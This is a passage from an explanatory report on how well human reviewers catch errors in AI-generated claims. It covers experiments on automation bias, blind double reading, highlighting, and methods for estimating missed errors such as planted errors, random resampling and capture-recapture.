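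In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (2024), people looked for target letters in images where a simulated model had drawn boxes around its supposed finds. As the model became more accurate, people performed better overall but also became more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter. The researchers concluded that people who had seen many correct boxes stopped looking carefully at what was inside them.

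These are all visual searches, which differ from reading a paragraph of claims. A reviewer with the source open can compare each claim with the source in turn, which may leave less room for habit. Most readers don't open the source, though, and skimming for anything odd is quite like a visual search. The low-prevalence effect probably applies to claims to some degree, but the size of the effect there is unknown.

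### From experiments to ordinary work

Evidence on motivation is mixed, so it is unclear whether accountability makes professionals more careful than paid volunteers. Rewards for accuracy made no significant difference to the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study, and a bonus did not help in Beck and colleagues' study. Rewards combined with feedback did help in Shaw and Nave's study. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that reward reduced the low-prevalence effect in a visual search. Rewards can make reviewers more attentive, but they don't provide the knowledge needed to recognise a conceptual error.

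Real accountability also involves higher stakes than a small payment, since a doctor can harm a patient and a lawyer can lose a case. Yet editors and reviewers at scientific journals are accountable too, and they let through most of the invented references in the biology preprints that Zhao and colleagues studied.

Stronger models change the kind of error as well as the number. If developers remove the obvious mistakes first, the remaining ones will be harder to notice. Beck and colleagues' reviewers caught 82% of mistyped or invented numbers but only 31% of errors in applying the rules, so removing only the first kind would lower the average catch rate even if the reviewers performed the same. Most of the planted errors came from researchers or older models such as GPT-4o, and may not resemble the mistakes that leading models make now. None of the errors planted in these experiments were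 in legal text or computer code.

Some results from studies of natural errors are more encouraging. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial published in 2026, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of a medical model's responses. They usually identified these, and their assessments contained fewer errors with the model than without it. However, because the 6.5% is based on the cardiologists' own reports, it may leave out hallucinations they did not notice.

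*For the record*, a 2026 review of software that writes clinical notes, cites a study of notes produced by speech recognition. In that study, human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, which implies that reviewers removed nearly nine in ten. A misheard word often makes a sentence read strangely, so these errors may be easier to catch than a fluent false claim. *For the record* also warns that omissions are especially hard to find.

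Doctors also use AI drafts differently in real clinics than in Biro's simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found that doctors in live pilots used few of the drafted replies and edited nearly all of those they used. In the simulation, every message came with a draft, and doctors sent many unchanged. The simulation may therefore overestimate how many faulty drafts reach patients. It may still accurately measure how often doctors overlook an error in a draft they decide to use, since editing a draft did not reliably remove the error.

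*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) looked for signs that doctors in a real-world trial had copied the chatbot's material into their notes. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the material from those of doctors who had not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but doctors could still have copied an occasional false statement without making their notes look different overall.

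The largest trial in Sánchez's review suggests that accountable experts can benefit from AI even when what they are looking for is rare. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by AI. AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups in the interim analysis. The trial measured the combined performance of the radiologists and the AI, so it doesn't show how often the radiologists caught the AI's mistakes. A team can become more accurate because its AI is good, even if its reviewers miss most of the AI's errors.

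## Changes to the review that raise or lower the catch rate

An organisation can change what reviewers see beside each claim, whether they form a view before seeing the AI's answer, and who else checks the work. Many changes only make reviewers more suspicious or more trusting, and some may leave the finished text worse than the AI's draft.

### Showing the source or an explanation

Software can save reviewers time by showing them the source passages that bear on a claim, or by having a language model explain why the claim is right or wrong. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, compared both methods with giving people the whole document.

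The 162 participants, members of the American public, judged AI answers to questions such as where a study took place or what it recommended. The questions were about three articles on wildlife conservation, and on average 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and another had a model's explanation.

The groups judged similar shares of the answers correctly (86%, 83% and 81%), and the differences could be due to chance, but they made very different mistakes. The catch and false alarm rates below are calculated from how many answers each group accepted and how many it judged correctly, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

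| What reviewers saw | Seconds per correct judgement | Catch rate, % | False alarm rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 74 | 9 |
| Three passages | 33 | 81 | 16 |
| AI explanation | 25 | 40 | 2 |

Reviewers with explanations were the fastest and missed most of the errors. If these rates held for 1,000 claims of which 50 were false, reviewers with explanations would let about 30 false claims through, and reviewers with passages about 10. But those with passages would also reject about 150 true claims, compared with 18 for those with explanations. Passages are better when a false claim would do real harm and rechecking takes little work.

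The trial tested explanations under unfavorable conditions. Irons and colleagues told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. A model told to look for mistakes might have done better. Still, the result fits an earlier experiment by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while citations reduced their reliance on wrong ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) includes that experiment among the 18 studies it reviews.

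Passages have limits too. For short answers, such as a location, the kind of support people had made no detectable difference. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than those with explanations, and perhaps more accurate than those with passages. Three paragraphs can't show that a list leaves out something from elsewhere in the article. The software also chose paragraphs that resembled the AI's answer, so a wrong answer could bring up the wrong paragraphs. Searching with the question alone would avoid that.

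The explanations raised reviewers' trust in the AI that had written the answers to 5.4 on a 7-point scale, compared with 4.3 for people with passages and 4.1 for people with the article. Asking reviewers whether they trusted the explanations would not have revealed the problem, because they trusted the explanations about as much as the other groups trusted the passages and articles.

### When checking seems worth the effort

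A common account of these results is that people check more when checking is cheap and mistakes are costly. In its simplest form, a check is worth making when:

chance the claim is false × catch rate × cost of the error > cost of the check

Suppose a reviewer thinks 5% of claims are false, a check catches 80% of those, and a missed error takes an hour to fix. Checking saves an average of 2.4 minutes per claim. Checking is worthwhile if the source is one click away and takes a minute to read, but not if finding it takes ten minutes. Few people do this calculation, but it predicts how they might respond to changes. Making the source easier to reach should increase checking, and greater trust in the AI should reduce it. A reviewer also has less reason to check if someone else will bear the consequences of a mistake.

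There is better evidence that the effort of checking affects the catch rate than that the consequences of mistakes do. Blanchard and colleagues found more reliable improvements from features that make an answer easier to verify, such as citations, whereas an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check. The work that follows a rejection also matters. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who had to correct the figures they rejected accepted more of the wrong ones.

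Rewards combined with feedback doubled the catch rate in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, which fits the other half of the account. But none of the studies in the review compared risky and harmless subject matter in the same experiment, so it is unclear whether people check an AI's figure for a drug dose more carefully than its date for a battle.

### General warnings and specific ones

Chatbots often carry a notice that they can make mistakes, which is easy to add but seems to do little. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students took diagnostic advice. In an experiment by Spearing and colleagues, discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of it in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of the false claims they read.

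A general warning applies equally to every claim, so it doesn't help a reviewer decide which ones to doubt. A reviewer who takes it seriously has to check everything or trust everything a little less. Bo, Wan and Anderson found a similar pattern when they gave 400 people flawed AI advice on logic and estimation problems. A permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied its answer each reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions. But these interventions generally did not make people better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice, and some people grew more confident after deciding badly.

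Specific descriptions look more promising. Cabrera, Perer and Hong told people where an AI system tended to fail, and this helped them detect its errors across three kinds of task. Someone reviewing a model's research summaries might be told that it often reports a correlation as a cause, and would then know which sentences to compare with the source.

Most of the work comes before the review. Someone has to test the model to find out where it fails, and test it again when the developer replaces it. A description of those failures could also draw reviewers' attention away from other kinds of errors, which would matter if the description were out of date. Blanchard and colleagues think the evidence for specific descriptions is limited so far.

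### Highlighting doubtful text

Highlighting goes further than a description by marking the doubtful passages themselves. The consultancy Accenture and MIT researchers tested it in an early field experiment. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) reports 140 participants, all Accenture research professionals. Each participant received ChatGPT text about two companies and had 70 hours to turn it into two executive summaries, using any sources they liked.

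One group saw plain text. Another saw possible errors in orange, with a list in blue below the text of things the prompt had mentioned but the output had left out. A further group saw both of these and also had likely correct text marked in purple. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* gives the results:

| What participants saw | Omissions found, % | Time taken |
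|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 17 | baseline |
| Errors and omissions marked | 54 | no significant difference |
| Likely correct text marked as well | 48 | 43% and 61% longer on the two tasks |

People who reviewed plain text missed 31% more errors on one task and 10% more on the other. Marking the likely correct text took a lot of time and did not help people find more omissions.

People overlooked about half of the omissions even though the blue list showed exactly what was missing, so the omission figures are less impressive than they look. Accenture's tool was also hypothetical. People as well as algorithms chose the highlights, so the experiment shows what a good highlighter might achieve. A highlighter that relied on a model's own confidence would leave many errors unmarked, and reviewers may treat unmarked text as approved. The researchers planted some unmarked errors, but the published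 results do not separate these from the marked ones.

Highlighting did not change whether people felt more aware of the errors to look for. In Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, the MIT researcher Gosline attributes this to overconfidence. People may also have been right that they had learned little, because they relied on the highlighting to find errors. If so, the benefit would disappear once the highlighting was removed.

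### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Another change is to make reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's. A reviewer who has looked up the heat content of coal coke and written down 24.8 million Btu per short ton will notice if the AI's answer is 28.0, but one who sees 28.0 first may judge only whether it looks reasonable.

Cognitive forcing functions are steps that make people think before accepting a suggestion. An experiment on nutrition decisions by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, listed by Blanchard and colleagues, found that these steps can reduce over-reliance on AI. However, Bo and colleagues' results suggest that extra effort can make people reject more advice without making them better at choosing which advice to reject.

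A reviewer who answers before seeing the AI's answer does the work that the AI was supposed to save, and someone who doesn't know how to find the answer can't use this method. It suits a few important figures better than a whole report. It also works only if reviewers commit to their answers, for example by entering them in a form that they can't change after the AI's answer appears.

### A second reviewer who knows the first verdict

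The same problem arises between two people. A colleague who receives a document marked "checked" knows the first reviewer's verdict and may simply adopt it. Suppose the first reviewer misses a share p1 of false claims. The second copies the first reviewer's verdict with probability s, and otherwise judges independently with a miss rate of p2. Then:

share both miss = p1 × (s + (1−s) × p2)

When the two miss rates are equal, s equals the error correlation, so copying 30% of the time lowers the catch rate as much as a correlation of 0.3.

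The first reviewer can influence the second even when the second doesn't copy the verdict. A note such as "confirmed on page 12" sends the second reviewer to the same page, where they may misread the same sentence.

#### Breast screening

In many European countries, two radiologists read each mammogram. Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues studied 87,487 mammograms from the Dutch screening programme in *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading*. The second reader could see the first reader's opinion only in alternate months. The programme recalled every woman whose mammogram the readers disagreed about. The team later estimated what would have happened if a third reader had settled the disagreements.

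| Second reader | Cancers caught, % | Women recalled, % | Cancers caught if a third reader decides, % | Women recalled if a third reader decides, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind to the first opinion | 83 | 3.4 | 76 | 2.2 |
| Sees the first opinion | 76 | 2.8 | 73 | 2.3 |

Blind reading caught more cancers but also led to about four more false alarms per 1,000 women. The third reader would have removed most of that advantage by overruling some readers who had correctly spotted a cancer, and the remaining 3-point difference could be due to chance. Blinding produces more disagreements, but the catch rate rises only if the team acts on them.

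Records of 1.1 million women screened in England, where other readers do settle disagreements, are consistent with this. The programme caught about 82% of cancers whether or not the second reader was blind to the first reader's opinion. False alarms were slightly less common when the second reader was blind. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman attending her first screening, the second agreed about 75% of the time if they could see that opinion and 70% if they couldn't. Knowing that the first reader had seen nothing wrong made no difference to the second reader's decision. The centres did not assign blinding at random, and first readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blind, so some of the reduction in false alarms probably reflects differences between centres.

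For AI claims, this is a reason to settle disagreements by going to the source rather than asking for a third opinion.

#### Medication checks

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it. The rules usually ask for independent checks, but nurses rarely check independently. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes a study in an Australian children's hospital where observers watched nurses give more than 5,100 doses. When the hospital required an independent double check, nurses performed one only 1% of the time. In 93% of cases, they shared information during the check.

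These shared checks had no detectable benefit. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses when they completed a required double check and 71 per 100 when they skipped it or did not complete it. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes. When the double check was optional, nurses made 29 errors per 100 doses if they chose to do one and 37 if they did not. Nurses may be good at recognising when they need help, although those doses could also have differed in other ways.

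Independent checks do better under controlled conditions. Westbrook's team ran a randomised simulation with 82 nurses and planted errors in the medicines:

| Nurses | Caught by one nurse, % | Caught by two checking independently, % |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66 | 78 |
| Less than five years' experience | 73 | 67 |
| More experienced | 63 | 83 |

The apparent decline among less experienced nurses could be chance. Overall, two nurses caught more errors than one, but they would have caught about 89% if their misses had been independent. They achieved only about half of that gain, and took five minutes longer over each set of medicines. Double-checking also helped in an earlier trial, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, but only 33% of the pairs assigned to it noticed a planted error, compared with 9% of those assigned to single checks.

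Westbrook wants hospitals to stop requiring double checks, partly because a US children's intensive care unit dropped them and saw no increase in errors over 40 months. The evidence supports this for double checks as nurses usually perform them, but less so for truly independent checks, which worked for experienced nurses in Westbrook's own trial.

*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, recommends that the second nurse compare the medicine directly with the original order and look at the first nurse's check only after finishing. Under the same procedure, two reviewers of an AI-written report would each receive the claims and the sources, record a verdict on every claim, and see the other's verdicts only at the end.

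### When each reviewer relies on the other

Reviewers relax when they know that someone else will check, even if the first verdict is hidden from them. Psychologists call this social loafing. Westbrook reports that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs than when checking alone. Pairs could still catch more errors overall. If a nurse catches 66% of errors alone and 60% as one of a pair, two such nurses whose misses are independent would together catch 84%.

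Loafing has to be severe to cancel the whole benefit of a second reviewer. If one person working alone misses a share p of false claims, two people whose misses are independent do worse only when each misses more than √p. Two reviewers who each miss 10% alone would each have to miss more than 32% when paired. If they tend to miss the same claims, a smaller increase in their miss rates is enough to cancel the benefit.

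Loafing can be severe when people share a checking task. In one laboratory experiment, people who shared the job of cross-checking an automatic system with a crewmate made significantly fewer checks than people working alone. The two crewmates together did not make significantly more checks than one person working alone.

Reviewers may also loaf when their partner is a machine. An article in The Psychologist notes that loafing is especially likely when people see little value in the task or a co-worker is performing particularly well. Both conditions can hold for someone who reviews claims that an accurate checking model has already approved. A team can test for this by planting the same errors in claims that reviewers believe the model has checked and in claims they believe it hasn't. If reviewers catch far fewer errors in the first group, multiplying the model's miss rate by the reviewers'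 miss rate will underestimate how many errors get through.

### Safeguards that encourage more risk

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that more guards could make the facilities less secure. Each new guard might help an attacker from the inside, which is a form of common-cause failure. Guards might also leave the work to one another. And people who feel better protected might take greater risks, which Sagan called overcompensation.

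Overcompensation could cancel the benefit of an AI check even if the check works as intended. Suppose a company uses AI for 1,000 claims a month, 5% of them false, and checks none of them, so 50 false claims get into use. A new check that catches 80% of false claims cuts this to 10. If managers then feel safe enough to use AI for 5,000 claims a month, the number returns to 50, and at 10,000 claims it reaches 100. The company may still benefit overall, because it also gets many more true claims. But the catch rate would stay at 80% throughout, so the company could not tell from it that errors had doubled from the original 50.

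The company might also become less careful about which claims it has AI generate. If it starts using AI for drug doses as well as meeting summaries, the same number of errors could do far more harm.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation of a security system that keeps adding guards, and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that the reasoning is consistent, but not how often real organisations behave this way. None of the trials in this section measured whether people took more risks with AI after gaining a new check.

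### Reviewers who make good work worse

A review can also damage work that was good to begin with. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, reports a randomised trial at Yale in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers completed professional tasks, either alone or with one of 13 language models. Experts graded the results out of 7, and a grade of 5 or more doubled a participant's $15 fee. Merali also collected answers that the models produced on their own. For tasks that involved analysis and writing, the average grades were:

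| Model | Model alone | Person with the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.5 |
| Weaker models | 3.3–3.7 | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models | 5.0–6.0 | about 4.3 |

People improved on the weaker models' work, but those using the strongest models received lower grades than the models did alone. People's grades did not rise when they used better models, even though the models' own grades did. Merali concludes that people made the best output worse.

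The trial doesn't quite establish that. Participants used the models through an ordinary chat window, so some may have asked poor questions and never seen an answer as good as the ones Merali collected separately. Others may have used only part of what they saw. The grades also measured overall quality, so they don't show whether people added false claims or removed them.

A medical trial by Bean and colleagues, summarised by Blanchard and colleagues, found a similar gap. Three models tested alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their usual resources. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that such a gap can arise from how people and models interact, so a model's score when tested alone is a poor guide to how well its users will do.

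Whether a reviewer adds more errors than they remove depends on how many were there at the start. Let f be the share of claims that are false, c the share of false claims the reviewer corrects, and h the share of true claims the reviewer changes into false ones. The review reduces the number of false claims only if:

f × c > (1−f) × h

If a reviewer corrects 60% of false claims but makes 3% of true ones false, a set of 1,000 claims with 200 false ones will have 104 after the review. A set with only 20 false ones will have about 37. This reviewer adds more errors than they remove when the error rate is below about 5%, so someone who helped a lot with an older model could do harm with a more accurate one.

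A reviewer who wrongly rewrites a true claim does more harm than one who wrongly rejects it, because the rewrite puts a new false claim into use, while the rejection only wastes some of the team's time. Teams can limit this harm by having reviewers flag claims instead of editing them, or by requiring a source for every change and checking the new wording as carefully as the old.

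## Estimating the errors that remain and deciding what to check

A finished report doesn't show how many false claims its reviewers missed. An organisation can estimate the number by planting errors, rechecking a random sample of accepted claims, or comparing what two reviewers found.

### Planting known errors

An organisation can test its reviewers as researchers do, by adding false claims to ordinary drafts and counting how many the reviewers reject. It should keep a list of the planted errors, because it must remove them all before anyone uses the text.

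Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, a catch rate of 80%. If c is the catch rate and n is the number of planted errors, the margin of uncertainty is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(c(1−c) ÷ n)

Here the margin is 11 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 69% to 91%. Halving the margin would take four times as many planted errors.

The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors remain. If the same reviewers rejected 60 real false claims, the drafts probably contained about 75 (60 ÷ 0.8), and 15 got through. With a catch rate of 91%, the number missed would be 6, and with 69% it would be 27. Harlan Mills proposed this method for software in 1972, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001). Critics replied that planted defects are much easier to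 find than natural ones. If the reviewers in this example catch only 60% of real errors, they have missed 40, not 15.

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewing tools. An earlier set had been too easy to be useful, so Litvak made this one harder, partly by deleting text. The best tool caught 71 of the errors, and all the tools together caught 93. The seven that no tool caught were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statement that all measures and exclusions had been reported.

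Catch rates differ so much by type of error that it is better to estimate each type separately. If reviewers catch 10% of planted omissions and find 3 real ones, there may be about 30 real omissions in total. Litvak points out that this method fails for types of error that nobody catches, since reviewers would find none however many there were.

The number of planted errors in each document matters too, because reviewers may search differently when errors are common. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) spread 12 errors of different types and severities over three copies of each paper and left a fourth unaltered. An unaltered copy also helps measure false alarms, once someone has checked whether the objections to it identify real errors in the original.

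Reviewers shouldn't know how many errors to expect. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), giving GPT-5.4 the expected number raised its score for reporting the right number of errors from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for identifying the actual errors stayed at 0.20.

A small audit can expose a bad check. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), a research team planted errors in a table of data it had taken from published sources, then asked a language model to check the table. The model caught only one of ten wrong publication dates. It also approved 40 entries that the team had put in the wrong row or column, and gave page numbers for them. Ten dates is a small sample, but the upper limit of the 95% interval for the catch rate is still only about 45%.

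Organisations can test human reviewers in a similar way. *Human review*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information to make sure reviewers' input is meaningful. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that people at leading AI companies usually review AI agents' activity only after other AI agents have screened it. When a model screens claims before people review them, the audit should cover both steps together, because testing each separately would not show how many errors get past both.

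### Rechecking a random sample

Rechecking accepted claims avoids the difficulty of inventing realistic errors. The team draws claims at random from those that passed every check, and someone examines each one in depth, for example by tracing it to its primary source.

Suppose the team has accepted 2,000 claims, rechecks 150 of them and finds none false. If the true error rate were p, the chance of this would be (1−p)^150. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 2%, so 2% is the 95% upper limit on the error rate. Up to about 40 of the 2,000 claims could still be false. For a sample of n claims with no errors, the general rule is:

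95% upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. It works for samples of more than 30. If the recheck does find false claims, the limit is higher:

| False claims in the sample | 95% upper limit | Limit for 150 claims, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 2.0 |
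| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | 3.2 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | 4.2 |

A team that wants 99% confidence after finding no errors should replace the 3 with 4.6, which gives a limit of about 3% for 150 claims.

The rule assumes that the recheck would have found any false claim in the sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes the same point about medical trials, where finding no side effects means little unless researchers looked thoroughly. If the recheck catches only 80% of false claims, the limit for 150 claims rises from 2% to 2.5%. If it repeats the original check, it will miss the same errors, so the limit will mean little.

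Sampling takes a lot of work when the acceptable error rate is low. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 accepted claims are false, a team would have to recheck 3,000 claims without finding an error. At ten minutes each, that would take 500 hours.

Errors often cluster, for instance when a model misreads one source and repeats the mistake throughout a report. Rechecking one claim from each of 150 reports is therefore more informative than rechecking 50 from each of three. The overall error rate can be low even when the rate for one category, such as legal claims, is high, so important categories need their own samples.

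The ICO expects organisations to document their sampling method, the sample size and the error rate they will tolerate. It is best to do this before drawing the sample, because a team that has seen the result may be tempted to adjust the tolerance. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track defects in random selections of AI-generated work, recording each defect's severity and the kind of human review the work had received. Records like these could show whether review is getting worse.

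### Comparing what two reviewers found

Two reviewers who check the same text separately provide a third estimate. Suppose one finds 24 errors, the other finds 20, and 16 are the same. The second reviewer found 16 of the first reviewer's 24, or two-thirds. If they also found two-thirds of all the errors, their 20 errors imply a total of 30:

estimated total = 24 × 20 ÷ 16 = 30

Together the reviewers found 28 different errors (24 + 20 − 16), so about 2 remain. If they had found only 8 in common, the estimated total would be 60. They would have found 36 of those and missed about 24, which would be a good reason to review the text again.

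Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. For small numbers, a version by Chapman is safer because it still gives an answer when the reviewers have no errors in common:

estimated total = (24 + 1) × (20 + 1) ÷ (16 + 1) − 1 ≈ 29.9

*Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* (Thelin, Petersson and Runeson, 2002) argues for reporting a range as well as a single estimate. In this example, the 95% interval runs from the 28 errors already found to about 33, so between 0 and about 5 remain if the method's assumptions hold.

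#### Why the estimate is usually too low

The method assumes that the errors one reviewer finds are no easier for the other to find than the rest. Suppose the text also contains 10 omissions that neither reviewer can detect. The reviewers' lists and the estimate of 30 would stay the same, but the text would contain 40 errors, and 12 would remain instead of 2.

The estimate is also too low when some errors are merely harder to find than others. In *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) simulated inspections of documents with 30 defects. In one set of simulations, each inspector had a 72% chance of finding an easy defect and an 8% chance of finding a hard one.

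| Hard defects, of 30 | Typical (median) estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% too low |
| 10 | 30% too low |
| 20 | 57% too low |

Counting true claims as errors, by contrast, makes the estimate too high. If 4 of the first reviewer's 24 "errors" are true claims that the second reviewer did not flag, the correct estimate is 20 × 20 ÷ 16 = 25, not 30. Biologists have the same problem when a faulty genetic test creates a "ghost" animal that nobody ever catches again, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains. A team should therefore confirm each error before counting it.

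The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers look for different things. If one concentrates on figures and the other on citations, they will find few of the same errors, even if together they find nearly all of them. This may be a problem when a person is paired with a model. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers of scientific papers commented on largely different paragraphs. Such a pair may find more errors together, but their overlap is a poor guide to how many are left.

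#### Results in software inspection

Software engineers began using capture-recapture for inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Briand and colleagues tested it on specifications that professionals at a NASA centre had inspected. Each document had 15 to 29 defects that the researchers already knew about. They combined the inspectors' results into teams of two to six and compared several formulas.

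Most estimates were too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no formula met the researchers' standard, which was a typical error of at most 20% and no wild overestimates. With three inspectors, one of the better formulas typically gave estimates that were 27% too low. For four or more inspectors, the researchers recommended a formula that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

A rough estimate may still be good enough to decide whether to inspect a document again. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models* tested the method on naturally occurring defects in student projects. Estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but still useful for this decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger found that Chapman's version usually led two-person teams to better decisions than never inspecting again, though those decisions were often right less than 70% of the time. Two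 reviewers of an AI-written report can reasonably treat a high estimate as a reason to keep checking, but a low estimate isn't enough reason to stop.

### Testing models with opposite claims

A team that uses two models as checks can detect some of the models' shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues do this with pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one.

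The share of pairs in which both models accept both claims is a lower bound on the share of false claims that both models accept. In the researchers' example, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, they also both accept the true claim, which is a visible contradiction. The lower bound is therefore 6%, while the actual rate of shared error is 10%.

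In the other 4 pairs, the models accept the false claim and reject the true one. These answers are consistent, so the test can't distinguish them from correct ones. The same could happen if a team asked two models whether the heat content of coal coke is above 26 million Btu per short ton, and separately whether it is 26 million or less. If both models had learned the wrong figure of 28.0 from the same web page, both would accept the first claim and reject the second, and the test would not detect the error.

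The lower bound can therefore be low even when the models share many errors. On four sets of claims, the test revealed 30% to 78% of the errors that pairs of models shared in their written answers, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. For probes of the models' internal activity, the range was 5% to 77%. The more consistently a model answers, the fewer of its errors the test reveals. Gorbett and colleagues also prove that, without known answers or further assumptions, nobody can rule out that every claim both models agree on is false.

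Each pair also needs to be worded so that exactly one claim is true. "The heat content is 28.0" and "The heat content is 25.0" are not opposites, because both are false. Two models that rejected both would be right, and if both claims in a pair were true, correct models would look wrong.

### Deciding what to check first

A team with limited time can rank claims by the harm that a minute of checking is likely to prevent. This uses the same quantities as deciding whether a single check is worthwhile:

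priority = chance the claim is false × harm if it is wrong × catch rate ÷ minutes needed

The harm from a wrong claim should include any errors it causes in claims that depend on it. For example, the wrong heat content for coal coke also made the plant's total and its budget wrong.

Suppose a reviewer has two hours to check a report with 40 claims. Assume that a full check catches 90% of false claims, that a three-minute light check catches 40%, and that a wrong key figure does 20 times as much harm as a wrong background statement.

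| Type of claim | Number | Chance false, % | Harm if wrong | Minutes for a full check | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures the decision depends on | 8 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 0.20 |
| Descriptions of sources | 12 | 20 | 3 | 8 | 0.07 |
| Background statements | 20 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.01 |

The reviewer could lightly check all 40 claims, or fully check the 8 key figures in 72 minutes and spend the other 48 minutes on 6 of the source descriptions.

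| Plan | False claims left | Expected harm left |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 4.2 | 24.2 |
| Light check of all 40 claims | 2.5 | 14.5 |
| Full check of the 14 highest-priority claims | 2.4 | 6.6 |

Both plans leave about the same number of false claims, but full checking leaves less than half as much harm because it removes most of the errors in the key figures. If the light check caught more than 43% of false claims, it would leave fewer of them than full checking, but it would have to catch about 73% to leave less harm.

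Gogovi (2026), in *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research*, also argues against checking everything with the same effort. Students on the course learn to check every reference that a general-purpose chatbot generates from memory. When a research tool extracts information directly from a paper, they check only a quarter of it, sampled across the different kinds of material. The right proportions will change as models improve, so a team should set them from its own audits.

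### Errors that look right

Reviewers may rank claims by how doubtful they look, which would put a plausible error like the wrong coal coke figure near the bottom of the list. Ranking claims by the measured error rate for their type helps, because a figure's rank then doesn't depend on how convincing it looks. But those rates may be out of date, and a plausible error can also belong to a type that the team considers safe.

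Automatic rankings have similar weaknesses. Gorbett and colleagues ranked claims that two models had both accepted, putting those the models were least sure about first. In the top tenth, 23% of the claims were false, compared with 10% in a random selection. The ranking is better than random selection at finding errors, but it puts the errors that both models were confident about near the bottom.

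The researchers also trained a classifier to recognise shared errors from the models' internal activity. On simple factual statements, reviewing the top tenth of its ranking found 78% of the shared errors. When they trained it on other kinds of claims, the same review found only 38%. In 67 of 428 such tests on new kinds of claims, the ranking was worse than chance, which a team checking only the top-ranked claims could not have noticed.

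Setting aside some time for a random sample can help the team notice errors in claims it would otherwise leave unchecked. In the example, the reviewer could fully check 4 source descriptions instead of 6 and use the 16 minutes saved to check 2 claims drawn at random from the 28 otherwise left unchecked. This would raise the expected harm left in the report from 6.6 to about 7.3.

The team learns very little about one report by checking two of its claims, but after 75 similar reports it would have checked 150. If its assumptions are right, about 13 of these will be false. If 30 are false, the claims at the bottom of the ranking are much less reliable than the team thought, and it should check more of them.
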